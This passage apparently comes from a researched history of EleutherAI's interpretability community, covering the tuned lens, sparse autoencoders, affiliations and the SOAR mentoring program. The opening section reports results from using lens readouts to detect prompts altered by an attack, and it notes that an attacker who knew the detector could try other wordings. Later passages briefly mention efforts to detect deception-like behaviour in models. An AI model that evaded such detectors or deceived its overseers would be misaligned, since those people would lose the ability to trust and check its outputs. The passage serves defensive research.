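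The table gives results for one of the two programs they tried. A score of 1 means the program always ranked attacked prompts as stranger than normal ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The baseline uses no lens and measures how unusual the middle layer's hidden state is.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without and with the attack | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
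| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens was clearly better than the logit lens on most benchmarks, but it beat the baseline, which needs no translators, on only one. The experiment also used a single attack with fixed wording. The researchers didn't test other wordings, which an attacker who knew about the detector could try, or harmless but unusual additions to a prompt, which might also set it off.

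They also used the readouts to measure how hard a question is for a model. They counted the layers it took for the model's top answer to stop changing, then used the Pythia checkpoints to find how early in training the model had settled on that answer. With the tuned lens, questions that took more layers also tended to take more training on all 11 benchmarks they reported. The correlation was stronger than with the logit lens on eight of them, and on two the logit lens gave a negative correlation.

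### How later researchers judged it

Researchers still use the tuned lens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained new tuned lenses on different text with a different training algorithm. On Pythia, their results agreed closely with those of EleutherAI's published lens (correlations of 0.94 to 0.99), so the results evidently don't depend on the details of the 2023 training procedure.

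The same team found that the tuned lens is not always the better choice. They wanted to know at which layer to steer a model, which means adding a vector to its hidden states to change its answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the plain logit lens identified the best layer or nearly the best for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens pointed to a layer three layers too early, where steering achieved just 8% of what was possible. The team thought this was to be expected, because a steering vector has to pass through the model's real output matrix without a translator.

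*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also reports disappointing results with a simplified tuned lens, which made readouts slightly harder to interpret in four of six models. This is only weak evidence against the full method, because the simplified lens could only rescale each number in the hidden state, while the full method's matrix can also mix them.

Belrose and colleagues thought the tuned lens would probably work beyond text. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on language models that receive images as extra tokens. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens for three of four combinations of models and only 1.8 percentage points better for the fourth. In one combination, it helped in the early layers but lost 31 to 44 points in the late ones.

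Some objections concern the idea itself. An attention head can write information into the hidden state that yields the answer only after a later feed-forward step transforms it. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), such a head looks unimportant through either lens. A single matrix can't imitate the feed-forward step, which can treat different inputs very differently.

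*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the method correlational because the lens may decode information from a layer without the model using that information. The causal experiments partly answer this, at least for the small models the team tested. The review's other criticism is harder to answer. Training rewards the lens for matching the final prediction, so it may skip the intermediate steps and show something like the final answer too early. For example, a model that has to work out which country a city is in before it can name the capital may represent the country in a middle layer. But the lens is trained to output the capital at that layer, and the better it does so, the less a reader learns about the intermediate step.

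A newer method avoids this target. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic described the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It also has one matrix per layer, but no one trains it to match a prediction. The researchers calculate how a small change to the hidden state at one position $t$ would change the last hidden state there and at every later position $t'$, and average over a thousand prompts:

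$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

The readout therefore includes words the model is inclined to output later, not just the next one. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They present the lens as a refinement of the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, it corrects for changes in coordinates between layers.

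### Who had the idea, and who finished it

Accounts of how the tuned lens began differ. EleutherAI wrote in its second retrospective that Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Stella Biderman developed it early in 2022. FAR AI's software documentation, *Tuned Lens*, credits the original idea to Ostrovsky and Biderman only. The paper does not list nostalgebraist as an author but thanks the blogger for discussions that led to it. Both accounts may be true if Ostrovsky and Biderman thought of the translators and nostalgebraist helped work them out, but there is no public record of the conversations that would settle the question.

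Ostrovsky then started a company, the others were busy, and the project, in EleutherAI's words, "languished for a bit", as volunteer projects often do. In the second half of 2022, Biderman opened her channel for Pythia. A friend told Belrose about the research there, and after Belrose joined, her first task was to finish the old project.

Belrose's route depended on the server being open, since the friend could hardly have told her about a private channel. The project already had a question and a formula to start from, so she did not have to find a question, run the first experiments alone and then persuade strangers to join, as Phang and colleagues had described. Biderman, who had helped to begin the project, was still around and became a co-author, so Belrose could ask her about the first attempt. CoreWeave supplied the computing power. Few newcomers get this much help at once, and Belrose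 made unusually good use of it.

She was new to the server and also worked elsewhere. The paper lists her under both EleutherAI and FAR AI, an AI safety research organization. Lev McKinney is listed under FAR AI and the University of Toronto, Zach Furman under EleutherAI and Boston University, and Jacob Steinhardt under the University of California, Berkeley. Ostrovsky, Logan Smith, Halawi and Biderman list only EleutherAI, which brings its total to six of the eight authors. These affiliations are only a rough guide to who worked as a volunteer. For example, Biderman had another employer, and Halawi had written the earlier study of false examples with Steinhardt.

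FAR AI's part is clearest in the software. When Biderman announced the code in *tuned-lens Library* on 5 February, the link led to Belrose's personal GitHub account. The paper instead gives an address under AlignmentResearch, the account FAR AI uses to distribute the software. FAR AI describes the library as a collaboration between its researchers and EleutherAI's, and the copyright notice in the documentation names only FAR AI (2023). In the server's history, the tuned lens was an EleutherAI project that FAR AI helped with, though someone who found it through its manual could easily assume the reverse.

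The author order has also changed. The tuned lens paper's entry on FAR AI's website, dated 14 March 2023, lists Ostrovsky fifth and McKinney sixth. The current version of the paper, from November 2025, lists them second and third, after Belrose. This gives more prominence to Ostrovsky, who had been there at the start. The new version also explains why some recent papers date the method to 2025, although people had been using it since 2023.

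### A channel for eliciting latent knowledge

By the second retrospective, in early 2023, Belrose's work had grown beyond the tuned lens into several projects. One was a search for sets of directions that would make a model's hidden states easier to interpret, which is the problem causal basis extraction addresses. Another was an attempt to detect behavior resembling deception.

EleutherAI grouped this work under eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of a contest that some members had entered earlier. In 2022 they had mostly treated it as a theoretical puzzle. Halawi's result gave them something they could measure, because it showed a model whose middle layers favored the right answer while its output was wrong. Such a model has, in a limited sense, information that its output does not reflect. However, the model in that experiment was copying a pattern in its prompt, and nothing suggests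 that it was trying to mislead anyone.

The eliciting-latent-knowledge project and Biderman's work on training over time caused crowding, so EleutherAI gave interpretability its own section of the server, with more channels divided more clearly by subject. Newcomers could now go straight to the project that interested them, though someone who followed only one channel was less likely to come across work in the others.

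## 2023 to 2024: paid staff, volunteer threads and sparse autoencoders

Many people posting in the server's new interpretability section still did their research after their day jobs. In March 2023, the organizers tried to change that for the most active contributors.

### A nonprofit institute

On 2 March 2023, EleutherAI announced that it was founding the EleutherAI Institute. It explained that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research alongside a forty-hour job, which was much the same reason Biderman had given for the departures of 2022. TechCrunch covered the announcement that day in *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*. Biderman told TechCrunch that a formal organization could employ full-time staff and take on longer projects than a volunteer group.

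Biderman ran the institute with Curtis Huebner as head of alignment and Shivanshu Purohit as head of engineering. Connor Leahy stepped down as an organizer but joined the board with Colin Raffel of the University of North Carolina. According to The Decoder, the backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face, Canva, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, and Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub.

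The Decoder reported that the more than twenty contributors now doing research full time worked for EleutherAI, and The NonProfit Times wrote that the institute would make their full-time research possible. EleutherAI's own wording does not specify who paid them. TechCrunch still described Biderman as a researcher at Booz Allen Hamilton, so the institute may not have employed all of the full-time contributors.

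The organizers promised that the Discord server would stay as it was, with "no intention of restricting access or hiding our research from the public". They also planned to start more interpretability and alignment projects in 2023, according to EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet*, a copy of the announcement on LessWrong. Volunteers kept the same access, but they now shared the channels with people who could work on a problem full time.

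### The interpretability grant

In late 2023, Biderman wrote in a forum discussion that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, had recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research. Open Philanthropy gives the grant as $2,642,273 over four years. Biderman apparently got the term wrong, which would make the grant about $660,000 a year rather than $880,000.

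The money was for research by Nora Belrose, by then EleutherAI's head of interpretability, and for hiring people to assist her. Biderman recalled that the application was easy. She and Belrose spent about half an hour explaining their research agenda to the foundation and another half hour on what they wanted to do next. The work they discussed included a new paper on sparse autoencoders, written mostly by people EleutherAI did not employ.

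### A separate server for small projects

Paying experienced researchers did not give beginners anything to work on, and in 2023 a server member called Victor started a separate Discord server for people who wanted small projects in mechanistic interpretability. AI Safety Camp, where teams of volunteers carry out safety projects, had been unable to take many of its applicants. One proposed project, on how transformers search for solutions, had been the first choice of 46 people. Victor thought there were too few projects and project leaders, and that anyone with basic computer science skills could learn the rest along the way.

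A reader of the announcement asked why these people didn't use EleutherAI's server, which was open to anyone and had over 22,000 members and a group of active interpretability channels. This was probably in early 2023, since the camp was still choosing its participants or had only just done so. Supporters of the new server replied that they had already advertised it in EleutherAI's #alignment-general channel. They thought EleutherAI's server was good for keeping up with AI safety, but that small projects needed a smaller, more dedicated community. One said that such projects weren't happening at EleutherAI, and that its server was "not the place to ask for technical support or beginner questions". The reader accepted that the two servers had different purposes.

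EleutherAI had hosted reading groups for beginners in 2022, but a beginner with a broken script still had good reason to look elsewhere. The new server did not become a busy research community. About three years later, Victor and a co-organizer, Burny, applied for funding on the grants website Manifund. They reported over 3,000 members but little activity for a server that size. They had been organizing events in their free time and, like EleutherAI's organizers, had concluded that this was not enough. They asked for up to $180,000 so that both could work on the server full time for a year, but admitted that even with the funding, people might not want to use it.

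### From Conjecture's toy data to a thread on the server

In June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham brought to EleutherAI's server the kind of small interpretability project that Victor's supporters had found missing there. The idea came from Leahy and Black's company, Conjecture, where Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had made artificial data from a known set of features and tested whether a simple network called a sparse autoencoder could recover them. Conjecture reported that it could, but the method still did not work well on real language models.

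Because Conjecture's code was proprietary, Cunningham and Logan Riggs rebuilt the experiment and released their own code in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, where they invited others to join them. They planned to continue until SERI MATS, a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers, began. Within a couple of weeks, they had also reproduced Conjecture's main results on very small transformers, as Cunningham reported in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*.

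Cunningham opened a thread in EleutherAI's channel for community research projects, and the work moved there. The first results came before the request for help, as is usual when a paper becomes a project. Riggs already knew the server, having co-written the tuned lens paper under the name Logan Smith. Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Sharkey, who was by then at the safety organization Apollo Research, co-wrote the resulting paper with Cunningham and Riggs.

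### Superposition

In this research, a feature is something about the text that a model represents, such as an apostrophe or the fact that the passage is legal writing. Researchers would like to find one neuron per feature, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its hidden state has dimensions. The hidden state of Pythia 70M has 512 dimensions, so only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. The model can represent more than 512 features, each with its own direction, if the directions overlap a little.

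Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and must hold three features. The model could space their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

When only the first feature is present, the hidden state is $(1,0)$, and its inner products with the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves only the first feature, which is correct. When the first two are present, the hidden state is $f_1+f_2$ and the inner products are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so the right features appear at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel out and the information is lost.

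Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rare enough that few occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret. In the example, the first number of the hidden state changes with all three features, so nobody could tell from that number alone which of them was present.

### How the autoencoder finds the directions

A sparse autoencoder has to work out the directions from a large sample of hidden states, without anyone telling it what the features are. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

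$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=M^{T}c=\sum_i c_i f_i.$$

Here $x$ is a hidden state, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of the matrix $M$ is the direction $f_i$ of one feature, and $c_i$ is the amount of that feature the autoencoder finds in $x$. The second equation adds the directions together in those amounts to give a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to minimize

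$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\sum_i |c_i|.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes total feature activity, which pushes most of the $c_i$ to zero.

The three directions above show why the second term matters. They add up to zero, so for any positive $t$,

$$(1+t)f_1+t f_2+t f_3=f_1.$$

An autoencoder could thus reconstruct $f_1$ perfectly with all three features active. But the sum of the amounts would rise from $1$ to $1+3t$, so the penalty favors $t=0$, where only the first feature is active. *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition* notes that $\alpha$ sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features, with larger values favoring fewer active features. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every $f_i$, because otherwise the autoencoder could have lowered the penalty just by making the directions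 longer and the amounts smaller.

The researchers worked mainly with Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M and took their text from the Pile. EleutherAI's community had already built both the models and the dataset. Each autoencoder trained on between 5 and 50 million vectors, and one training run took less than an hour on a single A40 GPU, so people who could not have trained a language model could do this kind of project.

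### Checking features by hand

On 5 July, Riggs posted an interim result, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. A monosemantic feature responds to a single kind of thing. Real models don't come with a list of correct features, so Riggs trained two autoencoders and looked for directions that were nearly the same in both, reasoning that "there are many ways to be wrong & only one way to be right".

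One feature, taken from a feed-forward step in Pythia 70M, seemed to detect the dollar signs that mark mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Riggs tried to disprove this. Putting the word "sold" before the dollar sign sharply reduced the feature's activity, while mathematical words increased it. The feature still responded faintly to "$ 100 billion tariff". It also drew on dozens of neurons, so it was not just a copy of a single neuron that already had one meaning.

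Riggs checked the 70 features on which the two autoencoders agreed most, spending about two minutes on each, or less than two and a half hours in total. A patient volunteer could have done this work. Features with less agreement generally looked more muddled, and most were almost never active. But Riggs added, after training on more data, that some of them did seem meaningful and had appeared in only one of the two autoencoders.

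### Scoring features automatically

Two minutes per feature is too slow for thousands of features, so the team adapted an automatic test from OpenAI. They measured a feature's activity on fragments of 64 tokens, then showed GPT-4 five of the fragments where the feature was most active and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean the description was useless.

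The first five features in one layer's dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, give an idea of what came out.

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

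Although these scores are modest and one description was worse than none, Cunningham and colleagues found that autoencoder features in Pythia 70M scored higher on average than individual neurons, random directions and the directions produced by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers, but by layer 4 one of the statistical methods, independent component analysis, did about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder hardly helped. The comparison somewhat favored the autoencoders, which had trained on more data because the team could not find a working GPU version of independent component analysis.

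### Changing an answer through a few features

A good description doesn't prove that the model uses a feature. To test this, the team gave Pythia 410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the next word should be "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the amount $\bar{c}_j$ of each feature. Then they ran the original sentence and changed a chosen set $F$ of features to the recorded amounts:

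$$x'=x+\sum_{j\in F}(\bar{c}_j-c_j)f_j.$$

If a few features encode the name, changing only those should make the model give the output it would give if the prompt named Vanessa. Changing the output by a given amount took fewer and smaller edits with the autoencoder's features than with principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. Even changing every feature did not exactly reproduce the output for Vanessa, because the autoencoder loses some of the information in the hidden state.

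Single features also had sensible effects. One was active on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". Other features were active on the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't". The team also traced a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis back to features in earlier layers for things that often precede one, such as acronyms and dates.

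The reconstructions lost considerable information. When the team substituted them for the hidden states after layer 2 of Pythia 70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The method also worked less well on feed-forward steps, where many features were dead, or never active. In their LessWrong summary, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, the researchers said they had not found all the features.

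A reader of that summary improved the paper without joining the server or running an experiment. The reader complained that the paper mostly cited other AI safety groups, and suggested related work from elsewhere. One of the researchers admitted a gap in their knowledge and promised to add more citations. The current version cites at least three of the suggested papers, on ways of building sparsity into a network from the start.

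### Whose paper was it?

When Biderman mentioned the autoencoder paper in her account of the grant, another reader was surprised that she counted it as EleutherAI's work. This reader thought that people at Apollo Research had done most of it and that EleutherAI had only supplied computing power, much as OpenAI had supplied credits for using GPT-4.

Biderman had already deleted her comment as off-topic, but she reposted it and explained in private messages, which she then summarized in public. Cunningham had opened the thread in June, and the work had moved to the server. Three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation. Biderman said EleutherAI tells volunteers on any project it organizes that they may use its name on the paper.

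The affiliations on the paper's first page match her account. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs, who contributed equally, all list EleutherAI, and none of them worked at Apollo. Cunningham also lists MATS (formerly SERI MATS), and Ewart lists the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Huben lists no affiliation, and only Sharkey lists Apollo. According to the team's LessWrong summary, Cunningham handled the automatic scoring and the feed-forward steps, Ewart handled the experiment with names, and Riggs handled the individual features and the links between them.

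"Hosted by EleutherAI" would describe the sparse autoencoder project better than "produced by EleutherAI". Sharkey's earlier work had inspired the project, and Cunningham and Riggs had begun it before moving to the server. EleutherAI didn't pay for the researchers' time. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Riggs, Open Philanthropy supported Huben, and MATS helped Cunningham. EleutherAI gave them a place to work, computing power from CoreWeave and advice from people on the server. Belrose discussed the experiments with them, and Biderman, Huebner and Leo Gao commented on drafts.

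The affiliation rule is generous to volunteers, particularly those with no university or employer to list under their names. But an EleutherAI affiliation doesn't show whether someone was on staff. The organization's list of publications, which includes *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mixes work by staff and non-staff, so a funder reading it would have to ask which work was done by staff.

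### What became of the project

The thread grew into a channel, #unsupervised-interp. By late 2023, Biderman believed that Cunningham had two more paper ideas there and that over half a dozen people were working on them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work*, Riggs published a long list of open problems and asked anyone who wanted to apply the method to get in touch on Discord. At least one reader offered to join. But Riggs addressed the invitation to researchers, so it may have put off the beginners for whom Victor had started a separate server.

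*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Huben, who had been listed fourth on the 2023 version, was now first. Meanwhile, Anthropic had shown that the method worked on a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Cunningham was by then one of Anthropic's authors. The server had again helped someone do work that a well-funded company wanted, even though the institute now paid salaries.

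### Different seeds, different features

Riggs had assumed in 2023 that two autoencoders would agree on features that were real. EleutherAI's own researchers later tested how often they agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same feed-forward step of Pythia 160M. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. The language model stayed the same, unlike in the PolyPythias experiments.

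Two autoencoders can learn identical features and store them in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. These autoencoders had separate directions for detecting a feature and for writing it back into the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared only if both directions led to the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

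Only 42% of the features were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight autoencoders. Two larger autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features and trained from different seeds, shared just 30%. The results barely changed when Paulo and Belrose compared each feature with its nearest neighbor instead of requiring one-to-one pairs, so the pairing method does not explain the low overlap.

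Agreement depended on the type of autoencoder. Most of these experiments used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Autoencoders agreed more often when trained with the older penalty that Cunningham and colleagues had used, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement with smaller autoencoders. Longer training also increased agreement, but adding features reduced it, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped that larger autoencoders would converge on one correct list of features.

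Features without a good match in the other autoencoder were harder to describe on average, but many made sense. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of whether it could be used to identify passages where the feature was active. The feature it was paired with in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words and was almost unrelated. Someone who trained only that other autoencoder might never have learned that the model represented such citations.

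So agreement between two autoencoders is still some evidence that a feature is real, as Riggs had supposed, but disagreement is poor evidence against it. It is harder to establish that a list of features is complete. Cunningham and colleagues had described an "ambitious dream" of listing every feature in a model and using the list to guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. A safety team could not give that guarantee if training an autoencoder with another seed might turn up thousands of features missing from its list. Paulo and Belrose recommended treating the features as one useful way of dividing up what a model represents, without claiming that the model uses exactly those divisions.

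They also found that a shared training seed could mislead other researchers. A separate team had matched features between neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had trained all of these autoencoders from the same seed, so some of the similarity between layers probably came from the identical starting points.

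## 2025 to 2026: many newcomers, a request to observe, and a mentored summer program

In 2023, Cunningham and Riggs started the sparse autoencoder project without asking EleutherAI, then moved it to the server once they had results. People can still start projects this way. But people with no research experience kept arriving on the server, and the organizers had no good way to get them started. Since August 2025, EleutherAI has also recruited newcomers by application through a mentored program, the Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR).

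### How many people take part

EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and outside collaborators. The staff may have shrunk since 2023, when The Decoder reported 20 full-time researchers.

EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 "community researchers", in over thirty countries. It doesn't give the server's total membership. The best figure with a date is still from early 2023, when a forum reader put the total at over 22,000.

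These numbers measure different things. A Discord server's total includes every account that has joined and not left, even those used only once, years ago. A monthly active member has presumably done something there in the past month, but EleutherAI doesn't say whether reading counts or only posting. It also doesn't define a community researcher, who is probably anyone who has worked on one of its projects.

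If the total is still about 22,000, then 200 active members are about 0.9% of it. The share at SpeakLeash, the Polish group, is about three times as high, but this comparison is shaky because EleutherAI's two figures are more than three years apart. Inactive members put very little burden on the server anyway. For a beginner, it matters more that staff and regular volunteers together number fewer than thirty and have their own research to do.

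### The request to observe

EleutherAI tells visitors that its community "specifically caters to researchers" and asks people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe". The request is nearly as old as the server, though it looks like a retreat from 2022, when Phang and colleagues promised minimal barriers to newcomers, whether they wanted to watch or contribute.

EleutherAI's *FAQ*, from its first year, already described the server as "research-focused" and "not an educational one". Beginners were welcome to lurk and to talk about subjects they knew, but not to ask basic questions. One answer is dated 27 October 2020, but the surviving version probably dates from early 2021. It includes news of the Pile's release, which happened on 31 December 2020, and was written before the group had chosen a license for its models, the first of which it released in March 2021.

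The same page welcomed contributors of "all backgrounds and experience levels", which matched the work available at the time. Someone who didn't know what a transformer was could still scrape Reddit links for the Pile. Interpretability has less work of that kind, so beginners welcomed under the same rule now have less to do.

The *Eleuther FAQ*, a later, undated page, again encouraged beginners to lurk and sent them to friendlier servers, such as the one run by the online course fast.ai. It also told newcomers to read the rules, introduce themselves and message the leaders of any project that interested them. A supporter of Victor's small-projects server wrote in 2023 that EleutherAI's server was no place for beginner questions, which matched EleutherAI's stated policy.

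EleutherAI has not publicly explained how its moderators apply the request to observe. Because it is only a request, they presumably direct persistent learners to the #communities channel, which lists the beginner servers, and don't ban anyone for asking basic questions. People must also decide for themselves whether they are learners. Eric Hallahan began by observing and later joined in, but a shyer student could follow the request and never join in.

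### What goes wrong on open servers

The fullest account of these problems in 2025 came from Seon Gunness, who had no formal education after high school. *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people* (Gunness, 2025) is about Discord research groups in general. Gunness used EleutherAI as the leading example of a successful group but didn't say which of the problems occurred there. Gunness knew the server well from doing a non-research project in the first SOAR, and is now one of the program's organizers.

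According to Gunness, members abandon many projects very early. Some stop turning up, and others only wanted to post an idea without doing the research. People from outside research also find it hard to accept that they can spend more than a hundred hours on something and get a bad result, and they may take criticism of their work as a personal attack.

Newcomers both overestimate and underestimate their own level. Among those who underestimate it, one person decides that all the projects are too difficult and leaves, when a week of trying would have been enough to become useful. Another never asks for help because they feel like an impostor. Gunness's standard was that someone who wants to help with a paper should be able to use standard machine learning software, and someone who wants to lead one should be able to reproduce a published result.

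A degree is a poor substitute for that test. A server that admitted only people with PhDs would have excluded most of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Gunness that only two of its soon-to-be eight members had finished a PhD, one of them in physics. Two others had bachelor's degrees in mathematics.

Gunness also described people who arrive with grand theories and want someone to confirm them, often after a chatbot has directed them to the server. Moderators ban these people, and Gunness feared that enough of them could fill a server with nonsense. A milder problem is that experts can struggle to work out what a newcomer means when ChatGPT has helped write the message. But Gunness was enthusiastic about chatbots as tutors, and recommended using one to reproduce recent papers and asking it to explain each choice in the code. A beginner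 who does that has less need for a server that answers basic questions.

Neither of EleutherAI's FAQs mentions AI-written text, though the server's own rules on Discord may cover it. Two forums that many of the same people read have published policies on it. LessWrong tells users not to post unedited or lightly edited chatbot text, but they may use a chatbot as an assistant if they add significant value and vouch for everything in the result. The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism community, first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. People who hadn't used AI disclosed needlessly, while others posted generated text and claimed to have edited it heavily. In July 2026 the forum's moderators began trying automatic labels based on scores from Pangram, an AI-text detector.

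Neither approach would transfer easily to a chat server. Most messages are too short for a detector to judge reliably, and a strict ban would also affect people who use a chatbot to correct their English.

### SOAR 2025

SOAR began, as many things at EleutherAI have, with a conversation in the #off-topic channel. Members were discussing the influx of people who wanted to contribute but had often never done research, and noticed that the server had nothing to get them started. They decided to run something like a hackathon, with no budget and little time. On 7 July 2025, Biderman posted EleutherAI's *Summer of Open Science*, which invited entry-level researchers to apply by 21 July for a program that would run throughout August.

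EleutherAI described the program in a retrospective the following May. Researchers from EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and other organizations proposed 12 projects. The organizers expected about 100 applications and got more than 500 in two weeks. After what they called a "somewhat chaotic" review, they accepted 142 people, or at most 28% of applicants. Two projects stopped after the first week, and the other ten continued to the end.

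At that point 99 participants were still active, which is 70% of those accepted and at most 20% of applicants. The organizers found this surprisingly good and expected a lower share to finish in 2026. It does seem good for unpaid online work, though the retrospective doesn't define "active".

Some people kept working on their projects for months afterwards. The organizers knew of at least four papers accepted at conference workshops, with more under review, and said that most of the participants involved were publishing for the first time. The four papers list 27 people in all. That is at most 19% of the 142 participants, and some of the 27 were probably mentors.

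Only one of the four papers is close to interpretability. The others are about continuing a piece of piano music, compressing audio for language models and how vision-language models fail at spatial reasoning. *Persona-Vector Routing*, by Ayesha Imran and Soham Chatterjee, proposes an "interpretable guardrail" against false statements by language models. A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to make things up. The paper apparently grew out of a project on improving prompts, since a participant called Ayesha I. says she worked on that project and that it let her contribute to publishable research.

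The project *Improving Automated Interpretability Techniques* has no paper on the list, but it may still have helped its participants. One of them, Charles R. W., went straight from SOAR to a fellowship at MATS, the mentoring program that had also supported Cunningham. Charles thought SOAR had made the difference between looking like an aspiring researcher and looking like a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". However, EleutherAI chose which testimonials to print and reported satisfaction only among people who finished the program, and the views of the other 43 are unpublished.

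### The 2026 projects

The second edition lasted five weeks, again online and coordinated through the Discord server. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* lists 16 projects, nine of them under interpretability.

| Interpretability project | Mentors | Places | Hours a week | What applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers for wrong reasons | Pranava Kumar (MIT) | 3–10 | 6 | Python, basic machine learning, some PyTorch or Hugging Face |
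| Effective rank and semantic compression | Aman Kumar, Mike Smith (IUCAA, India) | 1–3 | 8–12 | Python, introductory machine learning, Linux |
| How models see the same sky | Kshitij Duraphe, Mike Smith, Shashwat Sourav (UniverseTBD) | 1–5 | 20–30 | Strong Python, PyTorch training code, remote Linux machines |
| Hierarchy in sparse autoencoders | Elena Golimblevskaia, Gonçalo Paulo (Fraunhofer HHI) | 3–6 | 10–20 | Python, PyTorch, sparse autoencoders, training a small transformer |
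| Seed stability in sparse autoencoders | Gonçalo Paulo (EleutherAI) | 1–2 | 15 or more | Python, PyTorch |
| Activation verbalizers | Gonçalo Paulo (EleutherAI) | 1–2 | 15 or more | Python, PyTorch |
| Subliminal learning and pretraining | Gonçalo Paulo (EleutherAI) | 1–2 | 15 or more | Python, PyTorch |
| Uncertainty across astronomical surveys | Shashwat Sourav, Mike Smith (Washington University in St. Louis) | 1–2 | 20–30 | Python, PyTorch, deep learning concepts |
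| Interpretability methods for scientific reasoning | Manjari Narayan (Surrogate Science Project) | 1–3 | 10 or more | Evidence of open-source Python work, experimental design or software testing |

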